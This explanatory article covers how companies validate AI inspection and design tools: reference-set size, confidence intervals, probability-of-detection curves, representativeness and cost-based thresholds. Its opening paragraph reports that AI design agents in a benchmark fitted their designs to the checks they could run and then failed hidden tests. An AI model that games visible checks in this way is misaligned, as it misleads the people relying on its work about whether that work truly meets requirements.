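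AI agents can exploit an accurate check in a similar way. *CADAgentBench* (Wu, 2026) gave design agents a simulation tool to use while they worked, then graded their designs with a separate program that applied loads the agents hadn't seen. The best of 11 agents scored 75.0% overall on 200 tasks based on real industrial parts and published standards. The agents tended to fit their designs too closely to the checks they could run, and then fail the final ones. This can happen even when the simulation is accurate, because a bracket trimmed until it barely survives a downward load may fail under a sideways one.

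The simplest protection is to run the full simulation on the optimiser's best 20 or 50 designs and choose among them by the simulated results. Engineers can also add those results to the training data and search again, or limit the optimiser to shapes close to those in the data. This limit makes the predictions more reliable, but it rules out the most original designs, which may be the reason for using the tool. An acceptance test should include designs that the optimiser picked, since those are the ones the company will be asked to build.

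### From simulation to series production

Rerunning the simulation removes only the surrogate's error relative to the simulation. Simulations also differ from physical tests, and prototypes differ from parts made in series production. Suppose a surrogate predicts a peak stress of 100 MPa in a part with a limit of 125 MPa. The full simulation gives 108 MPa, so a company might report an 8% error for the surrogate, but that figure covers only the first step. A test on a prototype then gives 118 MPa, and the worst parts from the production line reach 130 MPa. No step adds more than about 10%, yet some of the production parts exceed the limit.

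Simulations often differ from physical tests because they treat a material as more uniform than it is. *Why Analyzing Large Automotive HPDC Parts Using Traditional CAE Falls Short* (2026), a Machine Design article from the technology company Keysight, describes this problem in the large aluminium castings that carmakers use in vehicle bodies. The metal's properties vary within each casting, which can change how the car behaves in a crash. A model that assumes uniform metal can miss some of the ways the casting could fail. Keysight has a commercial interest in more detailed simulation, but its point about the metal is sound.

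A surrogate trained on simulations that assume uniform metal would also miss the effects of variation in the metal, so engineers have to build and test some of the designs. They can afford to test only a few, so it makes sense to include designs that the optimiser has pushed close to a limit, where a modest error would change whether the design passes.

Variation between units is the main reason a design can work as a prototype but fail in series production. Med Device Online's *How To Validate And Hold Tolerances*, an article by the micro-moulding company Accumold, warns that a medical device that fits perfectly in the laboratory can still fail at production scale. Suppose the clearance between a lid and its case averages 0.15 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.06 mm. The lid won't fit if the clearance is below zero, which is 2.5 standard deviations below the average and happens in about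 0.6% of units. There is a 97% chance that five prototypes would all fit, but in a run of 100,000 units, about 620 would not.

Production tooling can shift the average as well. If the prototypes were printed and the moulded lids come out 0.05 mm larger, the average clearance falls to 0.10 mm and about 4.8% of the lids won't fit. The design file hasn't changed, so its score against any reference shape stays the same. To find this fault before the full run, the manufacturer has to make a pilot batch with the production tools and measure enough units to estimate the variation.

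## How large and how varied must the reference set be?

A reference dataset is a sample of the cases a tool will meet, so the score is an estimate of how well the tool works. The hypothetical drawing reviewer caught 46 of 50 faulty drawings, a sensitivity of 92%. With another 50 faulty drawings, it might have caught 43 or 49. A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well. If a company repeated the test many times with new drawings and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity.

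The interval in most textbooks, called the Wald interval, runs from 84.5% to 99.5% here. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that it can be unsuitable even for fairly large samples. It fails badly near 100%. If the reviewer had caught all 50 faults, the Wald interval would run from 100% to 100%, as if 50 drawings could prove that it never misses anything. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

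( p̂ + t/2 ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + t/(4n) ) ) / (1 + t)

Here p̂ is the measured share, n is the number of cases, z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and t is z²/n. For 46 of 50, t is 3.84 / 50 = 0.077, and the interval is (0.958 ± 0.084) / 1.077, or about 81% to 97%. (Lu's guide prints t²/4 throughout where t/4 belongs, which makes its intervals too narrow.)

The company therefore can't tell from this test whether the reviewer misses one fault in 30 or one in five. The 450 sound drawings give a tighter interval for specificity, from 91% to 96%, but they don't narrow the interval for sensitivity, which is measured only on faulty drawings.

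Lu also gives a formula for planning the size of a test, n ≥ z² × p(1 − p) / δ², where p is the expected result and δ is the acceptable error either way. To measure a sensitivity of about 92% to within three percentage points, the company needs 3.84 × 0.92 × 0.08 / 0.03² ≈ 314 faulty drawings, and halving the error would take four times as many. If one drawing in a hundred is faulty, engineers would have to check about 31,400 ordinary drawings to find 314 faulty ones.

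### Tests without a miss

A company may want to show only that a tool's sensitivity is above some minimum. If the true sensitivity is p, the tool has a probability of pⁿ of catching all n independent faults. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for n gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(p).

| Sensitivity to show with 95% confidence | Calculation | Faulty cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −2.996 / −0.1054 = 28.4 | 29 |
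| 95% | −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4 | 59 |
| 99% | −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1 | 299 |

Inspectors who look for cracks in aircraft parts call the top row the "29 out of 29" method. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of a handbook on designing structures to tolerate damage, also lists how many cracks a test needs to show 90% if the inspection misses some: 46 for one miss, 61 for two, 75 for three and 89 for four. The drawing reviewer missed four in 50, so its result falls well short of showing 90%.

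Small tests that allow no misses also reject many good tools. A tool with a sensitivity of 97.6% has only about an even chance of catching 29 out of 29 cracks (0.976²⁹ ≈ 0.49). According to AFGROW, testers need at least 17 more cracks after a single miss. They should choose the larger test before they start, because if they add the 17 cracks only after a miss, a tool with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% has a 7.2% chance of passing, above the intended maximum of 5%.

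### Probability of detection

The 29 cracks must all be about the same size, because the result applies only to that size. According to AFGROW, this is one reason engineers now prefer to estimate a whole curve showing the probability of detection (POD) for each flaw size. The standard guide, the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), describes the aim as finding the largest crack the inspection can miss rather than the smallest it can find.

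When the inspection result is simply a hit or a miss, engineers usually fit a curve of the form

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁ × a

where p is the probability of detection, a is the crack's length or its logarithm, and the two βs come from the test results. Suppose β₀ is −2 and β₁ is 2 per millimetre. The inspection then finds 50% of 1 mm cracks, 88% of 2 mm cracks and 98% of 3 mm cracks. It finds 90% of cracks that are (ln 9 + 2) / 2 = 2.1 mm long. Engineers add a margin for the uncertainty of the fitted curve, and use the resulting length when they calculate how far a missed crack could grow.

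The curve also shows why a single sensitivity figure can mislead. This inspection would score 98% on a dataset of 3 mm cracks, but 74% if half the cracks were 1 mm long. A company can avoid this by recording each fault's severity in its reference dataset and reporting the results by severity.

The Department of Defense recommends at least 60 flawed sites for hit-or-miss results, and at least three times as many sites without flaws. Most of the flaws should fall in the size range where the probability of detection rises from low to high, since cracks that everyone finds or everyone misses add little information.

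Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, fitted curves for a neural network using 239 photographs in which inspectors' marks on the steel showed the length of the crack. For cracks under 150 mm, the network did better than two published estimates for human inspectors. But an inspector had already found all of these cracks, so the photographs can't show how well the network detects cracks that inspectors overlook. The marks may also have helped the network. The human estimates come from other cracks, so the comparison is indirect.

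Some assumptions behind POD hold less well for AI, including the assumption that detection depends mainly on a flaw's size. Kompanets and colleagues found that detection also depended on resolution, which they had to model separately. A neural network might miss a long crack because of an unfamiliar shade of paint, and a curve that always rises with size would not show the miss. Many design faults, such as a missing dimension, have no size.

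A test for AI needs flaws from the whole range, which makes it larger than a test in which engineers use only the worst flaws and argue from physics that the rest are easier. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), guidance from a European network on nuclear inspection, says the case for a machine-learning system is expected to rely more on experiments than on physical reasoning. It adds that the worst cases may be different for such a system.

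POD curves also average over everything except size. Suppose a tool finds 99% of 3 mm cracks on nine-tenths of parts but only 59% on the other tenth, which have a rough surface. Its POD for 3 mm cracks is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 59 = 95%, which hides the low detection rate on rough parts. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) cites an argument for instead reporting a low quantile, a POD that most parts or conditions exceed, when safety is at stake.

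Finally, a POD result describes one fixed system, so it would not carry over to a model that keeps learning. The standards body ASTM (2021) limits its guide on software-assisted defect recognition to systems whose code and parameters stay fixed after qualification.

### Many pictures of one part

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Ten photographs of one cracked casting are not independent, because a model that misses the crack in one will probably miss it in others. The Department of Defense illustrates this with a barrel of red and green apples. If five inspectors agree that one apple is red, their agreement provides information about the inspectors but nothing more about how many apples in the barrel are red.

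Statisticians estimate the loss with a formula. If each of k parts has m photographs, and the results for two photographs of the same part have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of cases is k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ). For 50 cracked castings with ten photographs each and a correlation of 0.7, the effective number is 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.7), or about 68. If the tool flags 460 of the 500 photographs, treating them as independent gives an interval of 89% to 94% for its detection rate, while using the effective number gives 83% to 96%.

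Researchers usually calculate such an interval from real results with a clustered bootstrap, as Singh and colleagues did for their CAD benchmark. A computer draws parts at random from the test set, sometimes picking the same part more than once, and keeps all the results for each part together. It then recalculates the score. After 10,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. By the same reasoning, Ferrari and colleagues' vial kit has 141 defective strips, not 1,410, because the machine's ten inspections of each strip belong together.

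### A count for every subgroup

A large reference set can still contain very small subgroups. If the 50 faulty drawings are split equally among five types of fault, there are ten of each type. Even if the reviewer catches all ten of one type, the company can be 95% confident only that its sensitivity for that type is above 74% (0.05^(1/10) = 0.74).

Showing a sensitivity of at least 90% for each of the five fault types, with no misses allowed, takes 5 × 29 = 145 faulty drawings. But a reviewer with a true sensitivity of 99% would catch the faults in all 145 only 23% of the time (0.99¹⁴⁵ = 0.23). With 61 drawings of each type and two misses allowed per type, the same reviewer would pass about 89% of the time. That takes 305 faulty drawings, so a company that sets a minimum for every subgroup has to keep the number of subgroups small. It makes sense to include the most drawings for the faults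 with the worst consequences.

### Comparing two tools

Two tools tested on the same cases tend to succeed and fail on many of the same ones, so comparing their separate intervals wastes information. McNemar's test uses only the cases on which they disagree. Suppose reviewer A catches 46 of the 50 faults and reviewer B catches 42. They disagree on six drawings, with A catching the fault in five and B in one. If the reviewers were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen 2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ = 22% of the time, so the company has no good reason to prefer A.

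A reference set with ten times as many faults can show a difference between A and B. If A catches 460 of 500 and B catches 440, their Wilson intervals still overlap (89% to 94% and 85% to 91%). But if they disagree on 30 drawings and A caught the fault in 25 of those, a split that uneven would occur by chance in only about one in 3,000 tests.

Even 300 parts may not be enough to choose between models with similar scores. In CADEngBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the most valid solids, 58.0%, followed by Kimi K2.5 with 53.3%. Gemini 3 Flash met the engineering requirements most often, 30.0% of the time, followed by Claude at 28.3%. Singh and colleagues found no significant difference between first and second place on either measure, using McNemar tests adjusted for the number of comparisons. They made the adjustment because comparing many pairs of models will produce some large differences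 by chance.

### Models that answer differently each time

A language model may catch a fault on one run and miss it on the next. Two models can each be right in 90% of runs but differ in how their errors are distributed. Model A has a 90% chance of being right on each drawing, while model B is always right on 90% of the drawings and always wrong on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
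| Right on a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Right at least once in four runs | 99.99% | 90% |
| Right in all four runs | 66% | 90% |
| Right by majority vote of three runs | 97% | 90% |

Running model A three times and taking the majority answer removes most of its errors. Repeated runs don't help model B, which needs better training or a person to check the drawings it can't handle. A test with one run per drawing would give both models about the same score.

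*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the consistency of 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a family counted only if the model answered every variant correctly in every repeated run, these five models' average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

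These figures aren't failure rates for ordinary work, because the researchers made the exam harder by building each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four runs. They also didn't test engineering. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which reading drawings and inspecting parts both depend on. Extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

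An engineering company can make similar families from its own cases. It might save a drawing at a different resolution, rotate the sheet or rearrange the views, none of which changes whether a hole is in the wrong place. If the reviewer's verdict changes between versions, at least one verdict is wrong.

Repeated runs and variants don't add independent cases. A test of 50 faulty drawings with four runs each still has only 50 independent cases, so its confidence interval should be calculated with a bootstrap clustered by drawing. If the company can do only 200 runs, running 200 drawings once each will give a more precise average than running 50 drawings four times each. Repeats are useful when consistency itself matters, but four successes are weak evidence of it, because a model that fails on a drawing in one run out of five will still get it right four times in a row 41% of the time.

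### Covering the conditions that vary

A dataset can have enough samples but too little variety, for example if all the parts come from one supplier and were imaged under the same lamp. Engineers therefore begin by listing what varies in production. The Department of Defense names surface preparation, inspectors, materials, sensors, calibration, process settings and imaging conditions such as brightness and ambient light. It advises starting with as many factors as possible and dropping one only after tests show that it has no significant effect. Testers should choose inspectors and sensors at random from those in use, because a test with only the best inspector is invalid.

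The number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Four factors with three values each have 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and ten such factors have 59,049. A common compromise, borrowed from software testing, is to cover every pair of values at least once, which takes only nine conditions in the four-factor case.

| Condition | Material | Lamp | Surface | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aluminium | New | Dry | A |
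| 2 | Aluminium | Aged | Oily | B |
| 3 | Aluminium | Different model | Dusty | C |
| 4 | Steel | New | Oily | C |
| 5 | Steel | Aged | Dusty | A |
| 6 | Steel | Different model | Dry | B |
| 7 | Brass | New | Dusty | B |
| 8 | Brass | Aged | Dry | C |
| 9 | Brass | Different model | Oily | A |

Every pair, such as oily steel or brass under an aged lamp, appears exactly once. The design also needs fewer faulty parts. With ten in each condition, or 90 in total, every material, lamp, surface and camera is tested with 30 faulty parts, just enough for the 29-case rule. Testing each one separately would take 12 × 29 = 348 faulty parts.

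A test set that covers every pair of values can still miss failures that need three causes at once. Here, oily brass appears only under the different model of lamp, so the test would not show whether the tool fails on oily brass under an aged lamp. The nine conditions include only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values. Engineers can add any other combination they have reason to worry about.

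Holding out whole sites or periods helps prevent leakage and tests many differences at once, including ones nobody thought to list. If a company has five factories, the developers can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every factory. They should report the worst result as well as the average. When they hold out periods, they should test on the most recent months and, if possible, a full year, to cover both the damp and the dry season.

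When a company tests whether a tool works at new sites, each site counts as one case, however many parts it supplies. If the tool works at all three of three randomly chosen new sites, the company can be 95% confident only that it would work at more than 37% of such sites (0.05^(1/3) = 0.37).

### Comparing the dataset with production

A company can look for differences it didn't list by training a classifier to tell dataset cases from production cases. This requires a sample of recent production cases, but not their correct answers. Engineers label each case by where it came from, train the classifier on part of the data and test it on the rest. An AUROC near 50% means the classifier can't tell the two groups apart. If it reaches 95%, the groups differ, and the cases classified correctly with the highest confidence often show how.

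The classifier may be detecting a harmless difference, such as the file format or the larger share of faulty cases in the dataset, so engineers should save all the pictures in the same way and compare sound parts with sound parts. A result near 50% doesn't prove a good match either, because the classifier may be too weak to detect faint scratches, or the production sample may be too small to include rare conditions.

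If the dataset contains the right kinds of case but in the wrong proportions, reweighting can correct the score, as it did for the moulding records. Suppose a test set has 160 faulty aluminium parts and 40 faulty steel parts, but 70% of the faulty parts in production are steel. Each part's weight is its material's share of the faulty parts in production divided by that material's share of the faulty parts in the test set.

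| Material | Faulty parts in test | Flagged | Sensitivity | Share in test | Share in production | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 160 | 152 | 95% | 80% | 30% | 0.375 |
| Steel | 40 | 32 | 80% | 20% | 70% | 3.5 |

The unweighted sensitivity is (152 + 32) / 200 = 92%. The weighted sensitivity is (152 × 0.375 + 32 × 3.5) / 200 = 169 / 200 = 84.5%, so the tool would miss 15.5% of faults in production, almost twice the 8% implied by the unweighted figure.

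The weighted figure is also less certain, because it depends mostly on 40 steel parts. Its 95% interval is roughly 76% to 93%, about as wide as a simple random sample of 66 faulty parts would give. A split of 140 steel parts and 60 aluminium ones would have given a much narrower interval from the same total. To calculate the weighted figure, the company also needs each material's share of the faulty parts, not of all parts, and it may not know this if its inspectors miss more faults in one material than in the other.

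### EASA's research on representativeness

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, whose method requires complete and representative data, commissioned a two-year project on how to verify that data are both. *MLEAP*, the project's 2024 executive summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, identifies more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness. The team reviewed over 80 references and tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks. These tasks included finding lightning damage and dents on aircraft, transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

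The methods gave some useful information about images and tables of numbers, but not about speech. None could isolate the effect of even a few of the factors, mostly because their developers hadn't designed them to measure completeness or representativeness. Galibert and colleagues call the results "fuzzy" and conclude that experts must interpret them and that no single tool is enough. They still found the methods helpful for organising an assessment. They recommend deriving the data requirements from the operating conditions before collecting anything, then using the trained model's behaviour to find gaps.

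This result makes it hard to justify certifying a dataset with one number. A coverage score has the same limitation, even when calculated exactly, because it measures only the share of listed conditions that the dataset contains. If the list omits the oil that a supplier uses to release castings from the mould, a dataset can score 100% without including any oily castings.

A random sample of production is worth adding to the cases that engineers choose deliberately, because it gives some protection against omissions of this kind. If one casting in a hundred has the oil on it, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one oily casting, by the same arithmetic as before. An attentive engineer can see from one oily casting that the list is incomplete, but one is too few to measure how well the tool handles oil. A sample of current production also can't include the oil that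 a supplier will switch to next year.

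## How should the accuracy threshold be chosen?

A company with a sound reference dataset still has to choose an acceptance threshold for the test as a whole and an operating threshold to apply to each case. A test result is valid only for the operating threshold used in the test. If a company approves a drawing reviewer that catches 92% of faults, and staff then raise the operating threshold to reduce false flags, the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of faults than the company approved.

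### Flat figures in project templates

Many teams start from a round number. *Cheatsheet — Golden Set*, a template for AI projects in general, requires an accuracy of at least 85%, an F1 score of at least 0.80 and at least 50 examples for a go-ahead. Such thresholds are quick to apply and will stop some tools that are plainly not ready. But a tool that never flags anything scored 90% accuracy on the 500 test drawings, so it would meet the accuracy requirement.

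That tool would fail the F1 requirement because it catches no faults, which makes its F1 score zero. The AI reviewer would also fail, with an F1 score of 75%. But F1 depends heavily on the proportion of drawings that are faulty. With the same sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 94%, the reviewer would score 93% if half the drawings were faulty and 38% if one in fifty were. A team could therefore make the same reviewer pass or fail by changing the proportion of faulty drawings in the test set.

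The minimum dataset size also leaves a tool's true accuracy uncertain. A tool that gets 43 of 50 examples right scores 86% and passes, but the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 74% to 93%.

### An acceptance threshold from costs

A company can instead work out what result would make the tool worth using. Suppose 2% of its drawings are faulty, a missed fault costs an average of $8,000 in scrap, rework and delay, and a false flag costs $60 of an engineer's time. Its current reviewers catch 85% of faults and wrongly flag 3% of sound drawings. Of every 10,000 drawings, 200 are faulty and 9,800 are sound.

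| Option | Accuracy | Missed faults | False flags | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 98.0% | 200 | 0 | $1,600,000 |
| Present reviewers | 96.8% | 30 | 294 | $257,640 |
| AI reviewer | 94.0% | 16 | 588 | $163,280 |
| Flag everything | 2.0% | 0 | 9,800 | $588,000 |

Ranking the first three options by accuracy gives the opposite order from ranking them by cost. The AI reviewer makes almost twice as many mistakes as the present reviewers, but most of its mistakes are cheap, so at its measured error rates it would save $94,360 per 10,000 drawings.

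The same calculation gives the acceptance threshold. At a false-flag rate of 6%, false flags cost 588 × $60 = $35,280. Missed faults can then cost up to $257,640 − $35,280 = $222,360 before the tool costs as much as the present reviewers. That amount covers 27.8 misses out of 200 faults, or 13.9%, so the tool breaks even at a sensitivity of 86.1%.

The tool's measured sensitivity of 92% is well above this, but it comes from only 50 faulty drawings, and the lower end of its 95% interval is 81%. At 81%, the tool would miss 38 faults and its errors would cost $339,280, far more than the present reviewers' errors. The test therefore doesn't show that the tool would save money. If the tool had caught 138 of 150 faults, its measured sensitivity would still be 92%, but the lower end of the interval would be 86.5%, which is just high enough to show a saving.

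A tool that really catches 92% of faults would catch at least 138 out of 150 only a little more than half the time, so a company that wants a good tool to be likely to pass needs a larger test. With 300 faulty drawings, 271 catches would be enough to pass, and the same tool would do so nearly nine times out of ten.

The false-flag rate is also uncertain, but it matters less. If it were 9% instead of 6%, the break-even sensitivity would rise only to 87.2%, and the result of 138 out of 150 would fall just short.

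The cost estimates are the weakest part of the calculation, because few companies know what a missed fault costs them. A company can instead calculate the break-even cost of a miss. Compared with the present reviewers, the AI reviewer prevents 14 misses but adds 294 false flags, which cost $17,640 in total. It therefore saves money if a miss costs more than $17,640 / 14 = $1,260 on average. Deciding whether a miss costs more than $1,260 is much easier than agreeing on an estimate of $8,000.

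Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, derive this break-even point in general form for AI models that look for defects in drone photographs of power lines. They warn that it depends on how common defects are, so a figure calculated from a benchmark's defect rate doesn't apply in the field. For the drawing reviewer, the break-even cost of a miss is about $231 if 10% of drawings are faulty, as in the test, but about $25,700 if only one in a thousand is. At that lower rate and $8,000 a miss, the company should keep its present reviewers.

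### When to flag a drawing

The same costs determine the operating threshold. If a drawing has a probability p of being faulty, passing it costs p × $8,000 on average and flagging it costs (1 − p) × $60. Flagging is cheaper when

p > 60 / (8,000 + 60) = 0.74%

so the reviewer should flag any drawing with more than about a 0.7% chance of a fault. At that threshold, an engineer would open about 134 drawings to find one fault. This seems wasteful, but 134 checks cost about as much as one miss. It does assume that the engineer checks the hundredth flagged drawing as carefully as the first.

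*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same rule for approving production processes: approve if the probability of failure is no more than the cost of a false rejection divided by the combined cost of a false rejection and a false acceptance.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in a hundred drawings scored at 1% is faulty. Many models' scores are not calibrated, and scores calibrated on one mix of cases are wrong for another. If the reviewer's scores were calibrated on the test set, where 10% of drawings are faulty, a score of 3.9% would correspond to a probability of 0.7% in daily work. Calibration is also hard to check at such low probabilities, because a thousand drawings scored at 0.7% would include only about seven faulty ones. It is often easier to try many cut-offs on validation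 data, weight the results to match the real share of faults, and keep the cut-off that costs least.

Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, point out that some inspection tools give only a verdict, with no estimate of confidence, even though wasting a good product and letting a bad one through have different costs. A buyer of such a tool can't adjust the operating threshold and has to accept the vendor's balance between the two errors.

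That balance is often set by tuning for a standard metric, and each metric implies its own costs for the two errors. Tuning for accuracy treats both errors as equally bad and puts the threshold at 50%. Tuning for F1 puts it at half the best achievable F1 score, as Muric and Minton (2026) note in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. Tuning for balanced accuracy flags every case with an above-average chance of being faulty, which here means above 2%. That threshold is too high for this example, where a miss costs 133 times as much as a false flag, because 2% is right only when a miss costs 49 times as much.

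*Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) used balanced accuracy to set its thresholds, which is reasonable for comparing models, but says that a sorting plant shouldn't adopt those thresholds. The plant should set its own on independent production lots, based on how many defective kernels it can accept, how many good ones it can tolerate losing and how many it can reinspect.

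False alarms can also be reduced without raising the threshold. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion*, a study of fuel injector needles, left the model and its thresholds unchanged and added rules taken from the factory's acceptance criteria. False rejections fell from 576 to 109 per 1,000 good needles, and the system still caught all 104 bad ones, so its true sensitivity is probably above 97%.

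### Parity, cost, ceilings and rigour

Minimising expected cost has the advantage of making the trade-off between the two kinds of error explicit, but it also lets savings in one place offset harm in another. If the AI reviewer missed two more dangerous faults than the present reviewers, that would add only $16,000 at the average cost of a missed fault, against a saving of $94,360. The company could set a separate cost for dangerous faults, but it would then have to assign a monetary value to an injury.

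Requiring parity with the present process, as draft Annex 22 would for critical uses in medicines, avoids that question. The company doesn't have to estimate the cost of errors, and it can easily defend the result because customers get at least the quality they had before. However, the existing process may be poor or unmeasured, and a tool may be better in one respect and worse in another. The AI reviewer, for example, catches more faults than the present reviewers but raises twice as many false flags. Applying parity to each metric separately would make the company reject the tool and forgo the saving, while applying it only to the total would again require a cost for each kind of error.

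A fixed ceiling on severe errors, such as the car industry's limit of 2% missed defects for an acceptable inspector, applies however much money exceeding it would save. This suits faults that could injure someone, since no reduction in scrap makes up for an injury, and it leaves little room for argument after an accident. However, the last few misses are usually the most expensive to prevent. On one production dataset, PatchCore met the 2% limit only by sending most of the good parts to an inspector. A drawing reviewer can be sure of meeting a ceiling of zero only by flagging everything, which would cost $588,000.

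*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) finds a similar effect when factories approve production processes from small samples. The more heavily the approval rule penalises false acceptance, the more good processes it rejects, and the increase is largest for processes only slightly better than the limit. A strict ceiling combined with a small test will therefore reject many tools that meet the ceiling.

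The fourth principle concerns how much evidence a company needs, and comes from ASME V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote for physics simulations of medical devices. The user first states the question and the model's role in answering it. The user then rates the model's influence, meaning how much the decision relies on it compared with other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision. Together, these ratings give the model risk, and a higher risk requires more rigorous checks. According to *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, the standard lists 23 factors to consider, such as the quality of the software and the relevance of the tests. For each factor, the user defines their own levels of rigour and chooses one to suit the risk.

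In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) applied the standard to one simulation with two roles. The plates are small titanium implants that hold broken ribs together, and the simulation predicts how they bend. In the first role, the simulation would be the only evidence that a plate with more holes is still strong enough, so Park and Lee allowed an error of up to 5% against bench tests. In the second, it would supplement bench tests on plates with new curves, so the limit was 10%. The first limit was stricter because the simulation had more influence in that role, though a wrong answer would have the same consequence in both. For the existing flat plate, the five predicted quantities differed from the measured averages by 2.2% to 4.7%, within the stricter limit.

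This approach concentrates checking where errors matter most, and a company can use it for design assistants that no regulation covers. A drawing reviewer whose "pass" is final needs much stronger evidence than one whose verdicts a second engineer always checks. But the standard doesn't set the accuracy threshold. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* describes the standard as a guide to how rigorous the checks should be, not a step-by-step method. Park and Lee take their limits from its grades of agreement, but those grades don't depend on how close a plate is to breaking. A 5% error is harmless if the plate is twice as strong as it needs to be, but not if it has only 3% to spare.

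The influence rating is also easy to underestimate. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance that borrows these ideas, gives the example of an AI system that checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume would have serious consequences, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, so the guidance rates the system's influence as low and the overall risk as medium. The low influence rating is reasonable for faults that affect a whole batch, but the sample adds little protection against scattered faults. If 1% of the vials were underfilled, a sample of 20 would contain none of them 82% of the time.

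A company can combine these principles. It can set a ceiling for faults that could hurt someone, use costs for everything else, and compare the result with the present process to check that nothing important has got worse. It can then use V&V 40 to decide how certain it needs to be. If a second engineer checks every drawing, a measured sensitivity above 86.1% may be enough. If the tool's output is final, the lower end of the interval should be above 86.1%.

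### Separate thresholds by severity and subgroup

Faults that cost $8,000 on average can vary widely in severity. Suppose 20 of the 200 faulty drawings have a severe fault that costs $62,000 if missed, and the other 180 have a minor one that costs $2,000. The average is still $8,000. If the current reviewers miss 15% of each kind, they miss 3 severe faults and 27 minor ones, at a total cost of 3 × $62,000 + 27 × $2,000 = $240,000, as before.

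Suppose the AI reviewer's 16 misses include five severe faults and 11 minor ones. Its overall sensitivity is still 92%, but the misses cost 5 × $62,000 + 11 × $2,000 = $332,000. False flags bring the total to $367,280, so the tool would lose $109,640 instead of saving $94,360. It catches only 75% of severe faults, so a separate acceptance threshold for them, set above that level, would have ruled it out.

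The operating thresholds should also differ by kind of fault. By the same formula as before, the reviewer should flag a possible severe fault at a probability of 60 / 62,060, or about 0.1%, and a possible minor one at 60 / 2,060, or about 2.9%. This requires a separate score for each kind of fault. With a single score, the company has to choose between missing severe faults and sending its engineers too many minor ones.

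Subgroups such as sites or materials may have the same error costs but different scores. A model trained mostly on aluminium parts might give faulty steel parts lower scores, so a single cut-off would miss more of them. A lower cut-off for steel can correct this, but the company needs enough faulty steel parts to set the cut-off and others to test it. If it has only a handful, it would be better to exclude steel from the intended use until it has more.

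### Letting the tool abstain

Some tools can return "undecided" and pass the case to a person. The drawing reviewer doesn't need this option, because a flag already sends the drawing to an engineer. The option is more useful when a machine scraps or releases parts on its own.

Suppose releasing a faulty casting costs $500, scrapping a sound one costs $40 and an inspection costs $5. Without an inspector, the machine should scrap any casting whose fault probability p is above 40 / 540 = 7.4%. With an inspector who is always right, releasing the casting is cheapest if p × $500 is less than $5, which means p is below 1%. Scrapping it is cheapest if (1 − p) × $40 is less than $5, which means p is above 87.5%. The inspector should check the castings between those two limits.

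| | Release below | Send to inspector | Scrap above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspector | 7.4% | never | 7.4% |
| Inspector who is always right | 1.0% | 1.0% to 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Inspector who misses a fifth of faulty castings | 1.25% | 1.25% to 25% | 25% |

The last row shows that if the inspector misses one faulty casting in five, scrapping a casting with a 50% chance of being faulty is cheaper than asking the inspector. Muric and Minton study this kind of two-threshold rule and assume perfectly calibrated scores and perfect reviewers, so their results show the most that human review could achieve. Even then, they find that, past a certain point, sending more cases to people brings hardly any benefit.

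Abstention can remove many errors if the tool is uncertain about the cases it would get wrong. *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman, 2026) tested abstention on 266,170 medical device reports from an FDA database. The model was trained with "abstain" as an extra answer and a setting that controls the reward for a correct answer relative to the reward for abstaining. The model does best by always abstaining if a correct answer's reward is smaller than the reward for abstaining, and by never abstaining if it is larger than the reward for abstaining multiplied by the number of possible answers. Abstaining on 10% of the reports reduced the error on the rest by 48%, and abstaining on about 30% made the remaining answers almost perfect.

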